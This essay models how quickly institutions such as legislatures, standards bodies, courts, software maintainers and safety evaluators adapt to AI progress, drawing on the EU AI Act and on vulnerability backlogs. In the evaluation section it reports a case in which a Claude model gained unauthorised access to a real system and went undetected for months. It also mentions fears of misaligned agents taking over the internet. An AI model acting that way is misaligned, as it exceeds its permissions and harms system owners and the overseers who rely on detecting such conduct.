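How long society takes to adapt depends on how long each institution takes and on which of them can work at the same time. If the legislature, the regulator and the courts each need five years, society might need five years when all three work at once, 15 when each must wait for the one before it, or something in between.

Engineers have combined durations since the 1950s with the *critical path method*. A planner lists the steps and draws an arrow from each one to every step that needs its output. The earliest time at which a step can finish is then

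finish = the step's own duration + the latest finish among the steps it needs

The longest chain of dependent steps is the critical path, and its length is the shortest time in which everything can be done.

Suppose a statute, a regulator's detailed rules under that statute, and a court ruling on what the rules mean take five years each. Each step depends on the one before, so the total is 15 years. Now suppose a new liability law, a change in university courses, and the replacement of insecure software in hospitals also take five years each. None of these depends on the others, so if all three start together, the total is five years. In a mixed case, the regulator waits for the statute while universities change their courses from the start. The total is then ten years, and the universities have five years of *slack*, meaning they could take five years longer without delaying overall completion.

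Calculating the total adaptation time is easy, and people mostly disagree about which steps depend on which. The diagram should have an arrow between two steps only if the later one cannot start without the earlier one. Institutions often do steps in order out of habit, even when they could do them at the same time.

### Parallel steps finish later than their average

The five-year total for parallel steps assumes each step takes exactly five years. If the durations are uncertain, society has to wait for whichever step turns out slowest, and that usually takes longer than the average step.

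Suppose the three durations are independent and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five years. An unfinished step then has the same chance of finishing in the next year, however long it has already run. Half of such steps finish within three and a half years, but about one in seven takes more than ten. After five years, there is a 63 percent chance that a given step is done, but only a 25 percent chance that all three are.

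The average wait for the last one is easy to work out. While three steps are running, the first finishes after 5 ÷ 3 years on average. The next takes another 5 ÷ 2 years, and the last another five:

5 ÷ 3 + 5 ÷ 2 + 5 = 9.2 years

With ten parallel steps instead of three, the average wait is 14.6 years. When three steps run in sequence, early and late finishes cancel out, so the average total stays at 15 years. Running them in parallel therefore saves about six years, not ten.

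| Three steps averaging five years | Average total | Shortest time between doublings, for a deficit of three |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 15 years | 60 months |
| In parallel, uncertain durations | 9.2 years | 37 months |
| In parallel, exact durations | 5 years | 20 months |

The exponential distribution is a pessimistic choice. If each step takes between two and a half and seven and a half years, with every duration in that range equally likely, the last of the three finishes after 6.25 years on average. The average wait is also shorter if the same cause delays all the steps, such as an election that stops work everywhere, because they then tend to finish together.

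### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, is a real chain of this kind. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), and the Council of the European Union (2026) dates its adoption to 13 June 2024. Many of its strictest duties concern *high-risk* AI. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, this includes AI used to sort job applications and AI used in safety components of products, for example in robot-assisted surgery.

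| Step | Original date | Position in late 2026 | What it needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | – | Done in 2021 | Nothing |
| Adoption | – | Done in June 2024 | The proposal |
| Technical standards | April 2025 | One in force since October 2026 | A nearly settled text |
| National authorities | August 2025 | Complete in 9 of 27 countries in June 2026 | Adoption |
| Conformity bodies | From August 2025 | Existing bodies have temporary powers | National authorities |
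| Duties for listed high-risk uses | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 | Adoption |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 | Adoption and, for some products, conformity bodies |
| Enforcement of these duties | With the duties | Postponed with them | The duties and national authorities |

Technical standards turn the Act's general requirements into instructions that engineers can follow. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write them. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, on quality management, in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it gained legal effect on 14 October, 41 months after the request. The standard for risk management is further behind. DIN, the German standards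 body, opened its project on that standard in April 2024 and was still collecting public comments on the draft until 11 November 2026 (DIN, 2026).

National governments were late too. Each had to name one authority to police the market and another to approve conformity bodies, the organisations that test and certify AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found that nine countries had named both by 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Twelve had partly complied and six had named neither. This is the problem of parallel steps on a larger scale. If 27 steps run in parallel and their durations are independent and exponentially distributed, the last to finish takes, on average, nearly four times as long as the average step.

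Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties. The proposal would make their start dates legally depend on the availability of standards or other guidance. According to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, duties for the listed uses would start six months after the Commission confirmed that these were available, and duties for products 12 months after, with a latest start date for each.

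Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delays the duties for listed uses by 16 months and those for products by a year. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to choose between postponing the duties again and letting them apply without standards.

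### Which steps really had to wait

Legally, the duties never depended on the standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, but it could also work from the Act itself. The amending law gives cost as the reason for waiting, since late standards and late authorities would have made compliance much more expensive. That may well justify the delay. But making the duties wait for the standards was a judgement about how much companies should have to spend, and someone more worried about high-risk AI could have let the duties start without them.

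Most of the listed uses did not have to wait for conformity bodies either. The Future of Life Institute explains that outside assessment applies to certain biometric systems and to products that already needed it under other laws. Those products do have to wait, because an authority must exist before it can approve conformity bodies. Lawmakers partly avoided this delay by letting bodies already approved under existing product laws assess high-risk AI for 18 months, under certain conditions.

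Naming the national authorities is the clearest case of a step that could have started earlier, because governments did not need finished standards to do it. Spain set up an AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the Act was law, but by June 2026 it had only proposed which authority would approve conformity bodies.

Work on the standards started before lawmakers adopted the law. If the Commission had waited for adoption to request them, and the first standard had still taken 41 months, that standard would have gained legal effect in November 2027, just before the postponed duties begin. Starting early also has a drawback, because the standards bodies received their request while lawmakers were still changing the text.

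The Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025 without standards. The Commission relies on a code of practice instead and had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026. Its power to enforce the duties began on schedule on 2 August 2026, though the unit that evaluates the models had only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

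The Act's adaptation lag depends on which duties one counts. Enforcement for general-purpose models came about five years after the proposal, and enforcement for AI in regulated products will come about seven years after it. With a tolerated deficit of three doublings, a five-year lag allows one doubling every 20 months and a seven-year lag allows one every 28. Seven years somewhat understates the lag, because companies may keep selling high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties begin, as long as the design does not change significantly.

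### Latency and throughput

An institution can start on the next change before it has finished the last, so even if one AI law takes seven years, the EU can deal with more than one major change in AI in that time. It has done so. The amending law also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and that ban applies from 2 December 2026, a year before the older high-risk duties.

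Suppose a legislature takes five years to pass a law, a regulator then takes three to write the rules, and companies then take two to comply. Each stage handles one change at a time.

| Change | Legislature | Regulator | Companies | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Years 0–5 | Years 5–8 | Years 8–10 | Year 10 |
| Second | Years 5–10 | Years 10–13 | Years 13–15 | Year 15 |
| Third | Years 10–15 | Years 15–18 | Years 18–20 | Year 20 |

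Each change takes ten years from start to finish, which is the latency. The legislature can start a new change every five years, so one is finished every five years, which is the throughput. A reform can improve one without improving the other. If companies learned to comply in one year instead of two, the latency would fall to nine years but the throughput would stay the same. If the legislature could work on two laws at once, each change would still take ten years, but the chain could finish one every three years, because the regulator needs three years for each.

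*Little's law*, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the two:

changes in process = throughput × latency

Here that is 0.2 changes a year × 10 years = 2 changes, which matches the table. In year 12, for example, the second change is with the regulator and the third is with the legislature. The law holds for long-run averages even when durations vary, as long as the queue does not keep growing.

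Little's law is also where the basic formula for the speed limit comes from, because the changes in process make up the adaptation deficit. But the formula holds only up to the rate at which the institutions can process changes:

tolerable rate = tolerated deficit ÷ latency, or the throughput if that is lower

Suppose each change in the example adapts society to one doubling of AI capability. If people tolerate a deficit of one doubling, the limit is 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1 doublings a year, and extra throughput would not raise it. If they tolerate a deficit of three, the first part of the formula gives 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3, but the chain can process only 0.2 doublings a year, so the limit is one doubling every five years. A long chain therefore implies a low rate only if people tolerate a small deficit.

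When AI progress is faster than the throughput, the lag grows with each doubling. For example, if capability doubles every two years, the sixth doubling arrives in year 10, but the legislature cannot start on it until year 25. Society adjusts to it in year 35, after a lag of 25 years instead of 10.

Lawmakers can avoid some of this by dealing with several doublings in one law. If each law covered three, the same chain could process 0.6 doublings a year. The EU did something similar when it added general-purpose models to a law it was already negotiating.

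Little's law also gives a quick check on real plans. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards and 35 under development at the joint CEN and CENELEC committee for AI, which dates from 2021. At that average rate of about 3.6 published standards a year, the 35 projects would take almost ten years. They will probably take less time, since a new committee publishes little in its first years. But to finish all 35 in three years, the committee would have to publish more than three times as many standards a year as it has so far.

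### When changes cannot overlap

Adaptations can't overlap when a later rule builds on an earlier one. The amending law requires the Commission to request further standards for companies that must follow both the AI Act and older product laws. These should be based on the harmonised standards for the AI Act, only one of which existed by October 2026. If every change in the three-stage example had to wait until companies had complied with the previous one, the long latency would lower the rate from one change every five years to one every ten.

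The same thing happens when the same people work on several stages or several changes. In September 2025 the board overseeing CEN and CENELEC's standards postponed new AI projects that the Commission had not requested. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that a working group first had to deal with the public comments on the standards already under way. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) then announced a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Its members were experts already active on the committee, who could not spend the same time on other drafts.

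Another shortcut let the standards bodies skip the final vote on a draft if the result of the public enquiry was positive. They would publish the first version sooner but would still have to deal with the comments in the next version, on which work begins straight after publication.

Overlap is also less useful if the technology changes before a rule is finished. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add one. Two years after adopting the Act, they banned the use of AI to generate intimate images, partly because systems that could do this had come into wide use in the meantime.

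A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that drafting a rule takes D years without interruption, that disruptive changes in AI arrive at random r times a year, and that each one forces the drafters to start again. The average time to finish is then

(e^(rD) − 1) ÷ r

| Average time between disruptive changes | Rule that takes 5 years to draft | Rule that takes 2 years to draft |
|---|---|---|
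| 10 years | 6.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 5 years | 8.6 years | 2.5 years |
| 2 years | 22.4 years | 3.4 years |

In the worst case, drafters have to start from scratch. The EU added a chapter instead, but faster progress lengthens the lag even when drafters redo only part of their work. The delay grows much faster for long drafts than for short ones, which favours short laws that leave technical details to a regulator. However, each detail left for later adds another step to the chain.

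## Finding the institution that sets the limit

If society had to wait for every institution to adapt, the slowest would set the limit on AI progress. There is always a slower institution to add, and adding more of them would eventually bring the allowed rate close to zero. A school system that changes mainly by hiring new teachers could need 40 years, since a teacher hired at 25 may work until 65. With a tolerated deficit of three doublings, that allows one doubling of AI capability every 13 years. The 27th Amendment to the US Constitution took 202 years to ratify, which would allow one doubling every 67 years.

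This rule goes wrong by assuming the same tolerated deficit everywhere. The 202-year wait did little harm, because the amendment only delays changes to the pay of members of Congress. A hospital that leaves a known security flaw open for a month may lose its patients' records. Each institution therefore has its own limit, its tolerated deficit divided by its lag, and the binding constraint is the institution with the lowest limit. It may even be the fastest, as in this invented example:

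| Adaptation lag | Tolerated deficit | Shortest time between doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Half a doubling | 48 months |
| 6 years | 3 doublings | 24 months |
| 20 years | 15 doublings | 16 months |

### Four questions for each candidate

Four questions help to decide whether an institution can bind.

1. What harm follows if it is late? If there is hardly any, the institution doesn't belong on the list.

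2. Can people reverse the harm? A court can award damages years after a copyright infringement, but nobody can undo a death. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that fast progress would force hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, and that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

3. Can another body stand in for it? An agency with emergency powers can act while a legislature debates, though perhaps with less legitimacy.

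4. Would money or staff speed it up? If so, paying for them is probably cheaper than slowing AI down, and the institution is a poor reason for a permanently low limit.

### The shadow price

Economists formally test whether a constraint binds by its *shadow price*, which is how much the best achievable result would improve if the constraint were slightly looser. An institution's shadow price is how much the tolerable rate of AI progress would rise if that institution adapted slightly faster. If the shadow price is zero, the institution does not limit the rate, however slow it is.

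The answer depends on how well institutions can substitute for each other. If they can't do so at all, society is like a chain, and the weakest link sets the limit. If a quick institution can fully make up for a slow one, the average lag is what counts. One formula covers both cases and those in between:

effective lag = ((L₁^p + L₂^p + L₃^p) ÷ 3)^(1 ÷ p)

L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the three lags, and p is higher when it is harder to substitute one institution for another. With p = 1 the formula gives the average lag, and as p grows it approaches the longest lag. The table applies the formula to lags of 2, 6 and 20 years, now with the same tolerated deficit of three doublings for all institutions. The last three columns show how many more doublings per century society could tolerate if one lag were a year shorter.

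| Substitution | Effective lag | Time between doublings | 2-year lag cut | 6-year lag cut | 20-year lag cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (weakest link) | 20 years | 80 months | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Partial (p = 3) | 14 years | 56 months | Under 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Full (average) | 9.3 years | 37 months | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the weakest-link case, spending money on the two faster institutions does not raise the speed limit. With full averaging, no single institution sets the limit, and the money should go wherever it is cheapest to cut a year from adaptation time. Partial substitution looks much more like the weakest-link case, since nearly all the gain still comes from speeding up the slowest institution. If, more extremely, any one of the three could do the whole job alone, the fastest would set the limit, at one doubling every eight months.

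Security is probably close to the weakest-link case, because attackers can pick the worst-defended target, and patching a bank's systems doesn't protect a hospital's. Copyright is closer to the averaging case, since companies and publishers can agree on licences while they wait for a court to rule.

### How long real institutions are taking

**Software patching.** AI has made it much easier to find security flaws than to fix them. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November 2026, more than double the 2025 total. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses its Mythos model to look for flaws in other people's software. After seven months, Anthropic had 37,966 findings and had marked 217 as fixed.

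That comparison makes maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, seem slower than they are, because they can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives a fairer count. By September, 2,096 flaws had been reported to maintainers and 202 had been fixed. Some reports were also wrong, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34. Even so, at the average pace of 31 fixes a month, the flaws reported by September would take more than five years to fix. Anthropic hadn't updated its public list of findings for months, so it may be recording some fixes late.

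Companies have old backlogs of security flaws too. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that 86 to 97 percent of the open critical and high-severity flaws at 1,293 firms were more than 90 days old. Flaws that firms fix quickly drop out of this count, so it doesn't show that they usually take more than 90 days to fix a serious one. But firms may have less time to fix flaws than before. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents, working from a rough idea of a flaw, found a way to exploit it before a patch was public.

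**Independent safety evaluation.** Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the models the company had on 15 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described the report on 14 August, and METR published reviews of two of the report's sections on 20 October and 5 November. The reviews came out 14 and 16 weeks after 15 July, and AI's time horizon now almost doubles in 16 weeks.

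The October review was also quick. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call it "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The November reviewers had much more access. METR, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If they had, outside confirmation of the early warning took almost four months.

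A faster review would not always be better. In May, METR (2026) judged the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate but accepted its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. One reason was that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. Evaluators have to wait for that kind of evidence, which is safe only if the model itself is safe.

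Companies can also be slow to notice problems in their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case from January in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real system. The company found it only in August, after staff assembled more transcripts for METR. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it.

**Courts.** Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued the start-up ROSS Intelligence in May 2020 for using Westlaw's case summaries to train a search tool. The judge decided in September 2023 that a jury should settle the main questions, postponed the trial two days before it was due to start, and reversed most of the 2023 decision in February 2025 (Stevens & Lee, *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*). The appeals court ruled against ROSS on 29 September 2026, six years and four months after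 the lawsuit began. This was the first US appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

The appeal in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* covered only two questions that the lower court had sent up early, so the case isn't over. ROSS's tool only retrieved passages from existing judgments, so the ruling also doesn't settle the law for AI that writes new text. But courts may have less adapting to do than the delay suggests. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and applied existing principles.

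**Legislatures.** The EU AI Act takes five to seven years from proposal to enforcement, and Amodei says that Congress can take several years to act. Officials can sometimes act in lawmakers' place within days, as they did with the export controls of June 2026.

**Universities and labour markets.** US undergraduate enrolment in computer science began to decline in fall 2025 and dropped again in fall 2026. If students were reacting to AI, their reaction began almost three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Those who started a four-year degree in fall 2025 will graduate in 2029, so the supply of graduates takes nearly seven years to respond. A smaller class may still be the wrong adjustment, because nobody knows how many programmers employers will want in 2029.

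The table puts these times beside the answers to the four questions, which are mostly judgements.

| Institution | Observed time | Cost of lateness | Possible substitutes | Would money or staff help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software patching | Most open serious flaws are over 90 days old | Theft and sabotage, often irreversible | Taking systems offline | Yes, up to a point |
| Independent evaluation | 14–16 weeks | Reliance on unsafe models, possibly irreversible | Companies' own tests | Partly |
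| Courts | Over 6 years to a first appeal ruling | Unpaid creators or blocked products, mostly reversible | Licences, settlements, new laws | Partly |
| Legislatures | 5–7 years for the EU AI Act | Missing or outdated rules, sometimes irreversible | Executive orders, codes of practice | A little |
| Universities and labour markets | Nearly 7 years for graduate supply | Lost income and wasted training, partly reversible | Retraining, income support | Partly |

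### Which institution binds

Amodei treats safety work and its evaluation as the limit. In the September essay, pacing means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If that timeline is even roughly right, a 16-week evaluation takes up much of the time available.

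The arithmetic can support this view even though evaluation is quick compared with other institutions. If people accept evaluators being half a doubling behind, a lag of 16 weeks allows one doubling every seven months or so, about half the current speed. If they accept a court being 15 doublings behind, a lag of six years and four months allows one doubling every five months, so the court would not set the limit even though it is about 20 times slower. Someone who tolerated only five doublings of outdated case law would conclude that the court does set the limit.

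Fist and Khan also worry most about security and control, but they think companies could loosen the constraint by moving talent and computing power from automated AI research into cyberdefence, biodefence and better safeguards. Capabilities could then keep advancing.

Those who think lawmaking sets the limit do not accept that companies can stand in for a legislature. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. On this view, the target rate must allow for all the years lawmakers need. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation that includes speed limits, so a slow Congress would delay those limits as well as the laws they are supposed to give it time to write.

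Nardo's 2023 argument for a compute cap focused on employment, because workers and companies take years to adjust. Labour markets are slow, but governments can compensate people for lost wages in a way that they can't for a stolen database or an epidemic. However, large-scale income support needs a law. If the legislature is late, the support is late too, and the tolerated deficit for employment shrinks.

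Security and evaluation probably set the limit for now, because the possible harm is large and hard to reverse and the substitutes for them are poor. That could change if AI started to replace workers faster than governments could arrange to support them.

### How the constraint moves

Speeding up the institution that sets the limit helps only until another one sets it instead. In the weakest-link example, cutting the longest lag from 20 years to six shortens the time between doublings from 80 months to 24. A further cut to two years gains nothing, because another institution still takes six years to adapt. A shadow price is valid only for small changes, so a government that used the initial shadow price to justify the whole reform would overpay.

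Software security went through several such shifts in 2026. Finding flaws used to take scarce experts a long time. Once AI did it quickly, the slow part was checking the reports and writing fixes. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, who says AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. Some organisations could afford to hire more people for this work. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found, according to Hendrix and Faler, but volunteers who maintain free software have no such budget.

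Faster patching then puts pressure on testing, because a hurried update can take a system down. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports this warning from former security officials. A hurried update may already have done this at the National Security Agency, where an internal network for classified information went offline on 17 November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the outage on patches fixing flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance.

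There is little evidence for Hendrix and Faler's suggestion that the rush to patch caused the wider series of outages that month, which also hit Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the government saw no sign that the outages were linked, and that Microsoft said AI had not caused its own. If testing does become the constraint, hiring more people to write patches will no longer raise the tolerable rate.

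Evaluation may follow the same pattern. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access much like an employee's. This could save them weeks of waiting for a finished report, but they would still have to work out what the evidence means. METR found that much of what it saw at Anthropic in October had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. More access and staff would help less with interpreting evidence, because the slow part would then be the science of evaluation.

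## Tracking the change that institutions have not yet absorbed

The backlog of software flaws from Project Glasswing grows whenever reports arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them. The adaptation deficit works the same way:

change in the deficit per year = new capability per year − adaptation per year

The deficit is the change that institutions have not yet absorbed, and it can be measured in doublings of AI's time horizon. It grows by the number of doublings AI makes each year and shrinks by the number institutions catch up on. It eventually settles at the rate of AI progress multiplied by the institutions' lag. But this assumes that institutions work faster as they fall further behind, and some may not.

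### Three ways institutions might respond

Suppose first that adaptation is proportional to the deficit. With a five-year lag, institutions absorb a fifth of whatever is outstanding each year. The deficit grows until that fifth equals the new capability arriving, which happens when

deficit = rate × lag

A doubling every seven months is 12 ÷ 7 = 1.71 doublings a year, so the deficit settles at 1.71 × 5 = 8.6 doublings, or about 380-fold. The gap takes a long time to open. Starting from nothing, it follows

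deficit after t years = rate × lag × (1 − e^(−t ÷ lag))

which gives 5.4 doublings after five years and 7.4 after ten. If AI kept doubling every four months, the deficit would settle at 15 doublings, or about 33,000-fold.

Some security teams speed up as their backlog grows. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly patches for July 2026, according to Hendrix and Faler. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle in September because AI was finding so many bugs.

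Now suppose institutions can absorb at most one doubling a year, however far behind they are. They keep up if AI progresses more slowly than that. At 1.71 doublings a year, the deficit grows by 0.71 doublings every year. After ten years it is 7.1 doublings, or about 140-fold.

| Years from the start | Deficit if adaptation is proportional | Deficit if adaptation has a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4 doublings | 3.6 doublings |
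| 10 | 7.4 doublings | 7.1 doublings |
| 20 | 8.4 doublings | 14.3 doublings |

The deficit is smaller at first in the ceiling case because those institutions work at full capacity from the first day. After ten years the two deficits are nearly the same size, so someone who measured only the deficit could not tell which kind of institution they had. They would have to measure how much change the institution absorbs each year, which stays flat in the ceiling case and keeps rising in the other.

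Even the ceiling case may be too optimistic about how fast institutions adapt. *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) quotes the writer Larry Downes, who holds that technology changes exponentially while legal and social systems change incrementally. An institution that absorbs one doubling of capability every year is improving exponentially. If institutions could absorb only a fixed amount of capability each year, they would eventually fall behind exponential growth at any steady rate.

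In the third case, overload makes institutions slower. For example, adaptation might follow

adaptation per year = (deficit ÷ 5) × (1 − deficit ÷ 20)

The first factor is the proportional response with a five-year lag. The second reduces that response as staff spend more time managing the backlog. Adaptation peaks at one doubling a year, when the deficit is ten doublings, and stops when the deficit reaches 20.

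If AI progresses at 0.75 doublings a year, or one every 16 months, institutions adapt as fast as AI progresses when the deficit is either 5 or 15 doublings. Below 15, the deficit returns to 5. Above 15, institutions absorb less than what arrives, so they fall further behind and then absorb even less. A temporary burst of progress that pushes the deficit past 15, the tipping point, therefore leaves it growing even after AI returns to its old speed. If AI progresses faster than one doubling a year, the deficit grows without limit from any starting point.

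Past the tipping point, the longer the delay, the more AI has to slow down for institutions to recover. With a deficit of 16 doublings, they start to recover if AI slows to less than one doubling every 19 months. At 18 doublings, it has to slow to less than one every 33 months, and at 20, even a complete stop doesn't help.

The curl project is an example of how overload could arise. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that people can easily generate a report with AI, while the project needs hours to days to assess each one. People running the same tools also send duplicates. In February 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after a flood of invented ones. The newer reports are much better, but good reports take longer to assess. The maintainers can usually fix a confirmed flaw quickly, but sorting reports takes time they could spend on repairs.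 Stenberg's account doesn't show that curl fixes fewer flaws than before, though, so it is better evidence of a ceiling than of a tipping point.

### What this means for setting a pace

A limit on the average rate of AI progress can allow very different deficits. Suppose institutions respond proportionally with a five-year lag and have settled at a deficit of five doublings. Over the next decade, AI progresses by ten doublings on one of three schedules.

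| Schedule | Highest deficit | Deficit after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling a year throughout | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| None for five years, then two a year | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Two a year for five years, then none | 8.2 | 3.0 |

All three schedules average one doubling a year, but someone who tolerates a deficit of six doublings could accept only the steady one. A limit that lets companies save unused progress, or borrow against later years, therefore needs a second limit on how much progress they can make at once.

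A pause reduces the deficit only if institutions keep adapting while it lasts. If they adapt with a five-year lag, a two-year pause cuts the deficit from 8.6 doublings to 5.7. If legislators turn to other business and the lag doubles to ten years, the deficit falls only to 7.0. If institutions stop adapting to AI, it stays at 8.6. Once AI progress resumes at its old rate, half of the best-case reduction is lost within about three and a half years.

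People can still adopt existing models during a pause in training. Evaluators would benefit from the pause because they would have more time to observe how released models behave. But courts and labour markets have to adapt to how much people use AI, so their deficit could keep growing throughout the pause.

Institutions also start with a deficit, which lowers the permitted rate. If people tolerate three doublings and the lag is five years, the simple formula allows one doubling every 20 months. At that pace a deficit that starts at 8.6 doublings would still be 3.8 after ten years. The rate that brings it down to the limit by a deadline is

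permitted rate = (tolerated deficit − k × inherited deficit) ÷ (lag × (1 − k))

where k = e^(−years allowed ÷ lag) is the share of the inherited deficit that would remain at the deadline. With ten years allowed, k is 0.135 and the limit is one doubling every 28 months. With five years allowed, the formula gives a negative rate, because even a complete stop would take five years and three months to bring the deficit down to three doublings. Whoever sets the pace therefore has to choose how long institutions may remain over the limit, as well as the limit itself.

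### When the speed alone causes the failure

The overload case is an example of *rate-induced tipping*, in which a system fails because conditions change too fast, although it could have survived the same conditions if they had arrived slowly. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes this from two more familiar kinds of failure, in which conditions pass a critical level or a random shock knocks the system out of its normal state.

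Their simplest model has an equilibrium that moves at a steady speed and a system that follows some distance behind. The system tips if that distance reaches a "tipping radius". To be safe, the speed has to satisfy

speed < tipping radius ÷ response time

This is the formula for the tolerable rate, with the tipping radius in place of the tolerated deficit. The system itself determines the largest gap, as with the critical rate for a population.

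Ashwin and colleagues also show how the simple formula can give the wrong limit. Their first nonlinear example has the same mathematics as the overload model above, apart from the units. In that model, the lag is five years when the deficit is small, and an institution can survive a deficit of up to 20 doublings if AI progress then stops. The formula divides 20 by 5 to give a limit of four doublings a year, but the true limit is one because the institution responds more weakly as it falls behind. If researchers measure the lag while an institution is coping well, they could therefore set the limit four times too high.

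A slightly faster change can turn a safe outcome into a failure. In a simple climate model, Ashwin and colleagues moved conditions between the same two states at different speeds. The temperature recovered at a speed of 0.18 a year but ran away at 0.19, a difference which no one could have predicted from the final conditions alone.

Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, explain when the speed of a change can cause a system to tip. They picture the system as a ball resting in a valley, with a hill beside it. A change in conditions moves the whole landscape. If the landscape moves slowly, the ball stays at the bottom of the valley and moves with it. If the landscape moves quickly and far enough, the hill passes under the ball, which then rolls down the other side. Speed can cause tipping only if the landscape shifts far enough to put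 the ball's old position beyond the new hilltop.

Ritchie and colleagues use the English power grid in 1990 as their example from a human system. Operators had prepared for high demand after England's World Cup semi-final, but the match went to extra time and penalties. Demand then rose so quickly that operators barely had time to react, and the country narrowly avoided a blackout. The researchers argue that the speed of the rise caused the trouble, and that the grid could have handled the peak.

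They also found that a return to normal conditions can cause tipping if it happens too quickly. Something similar could happen if a government suddenly withdrew AI systems that hospitals had reorganised their work around. That is a reason to phase in a drastic slowdown where people already depend on the technology, though slowing the development of new models would not take existing ones away.

Rate-induced tipping would apply to an institution only if three things were true. First, the institution must be able to cope with each level of AI if it has enough time, since otherwise slower progress only postpones the failure. Second, once it is far enough behind, the lag itself must make it fall further behind. Third, it must be unable to recover from that state once AI stops changing, since an institution that recovers has only adapted late.

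An overworked court probably fails the last test, because it keeps deciding cases and can work through the queue when fewer new ones arrive. A volunteer software project is more likely to pass, because exhausted maintainers may quit and leave more work for the rest. An unemployment fund financed by a wage tax is also more likely to pass, since mass job losses would raise its costs and cut its income at the same time.

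Researchers have studied these mechanisms much less in institutions than in nature. Ashwin and colleagues mention the social sciences only as a possible application. WTW's *The potential for rate induced climate tipping points in insurance markets* (2023) extends the idea to insurers by analogy, which isn't enough to determine a critical speed. *Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence* (2026) cites rules for case studies that require evidence of the feedback mechanism, not just of fast change, to support a claim of tipping. Nobody appears to have met that standard for a court or legislature facing AI. Even in ecology, *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) reports that most studies had used models with only a few variables, while a national economy has a great many.

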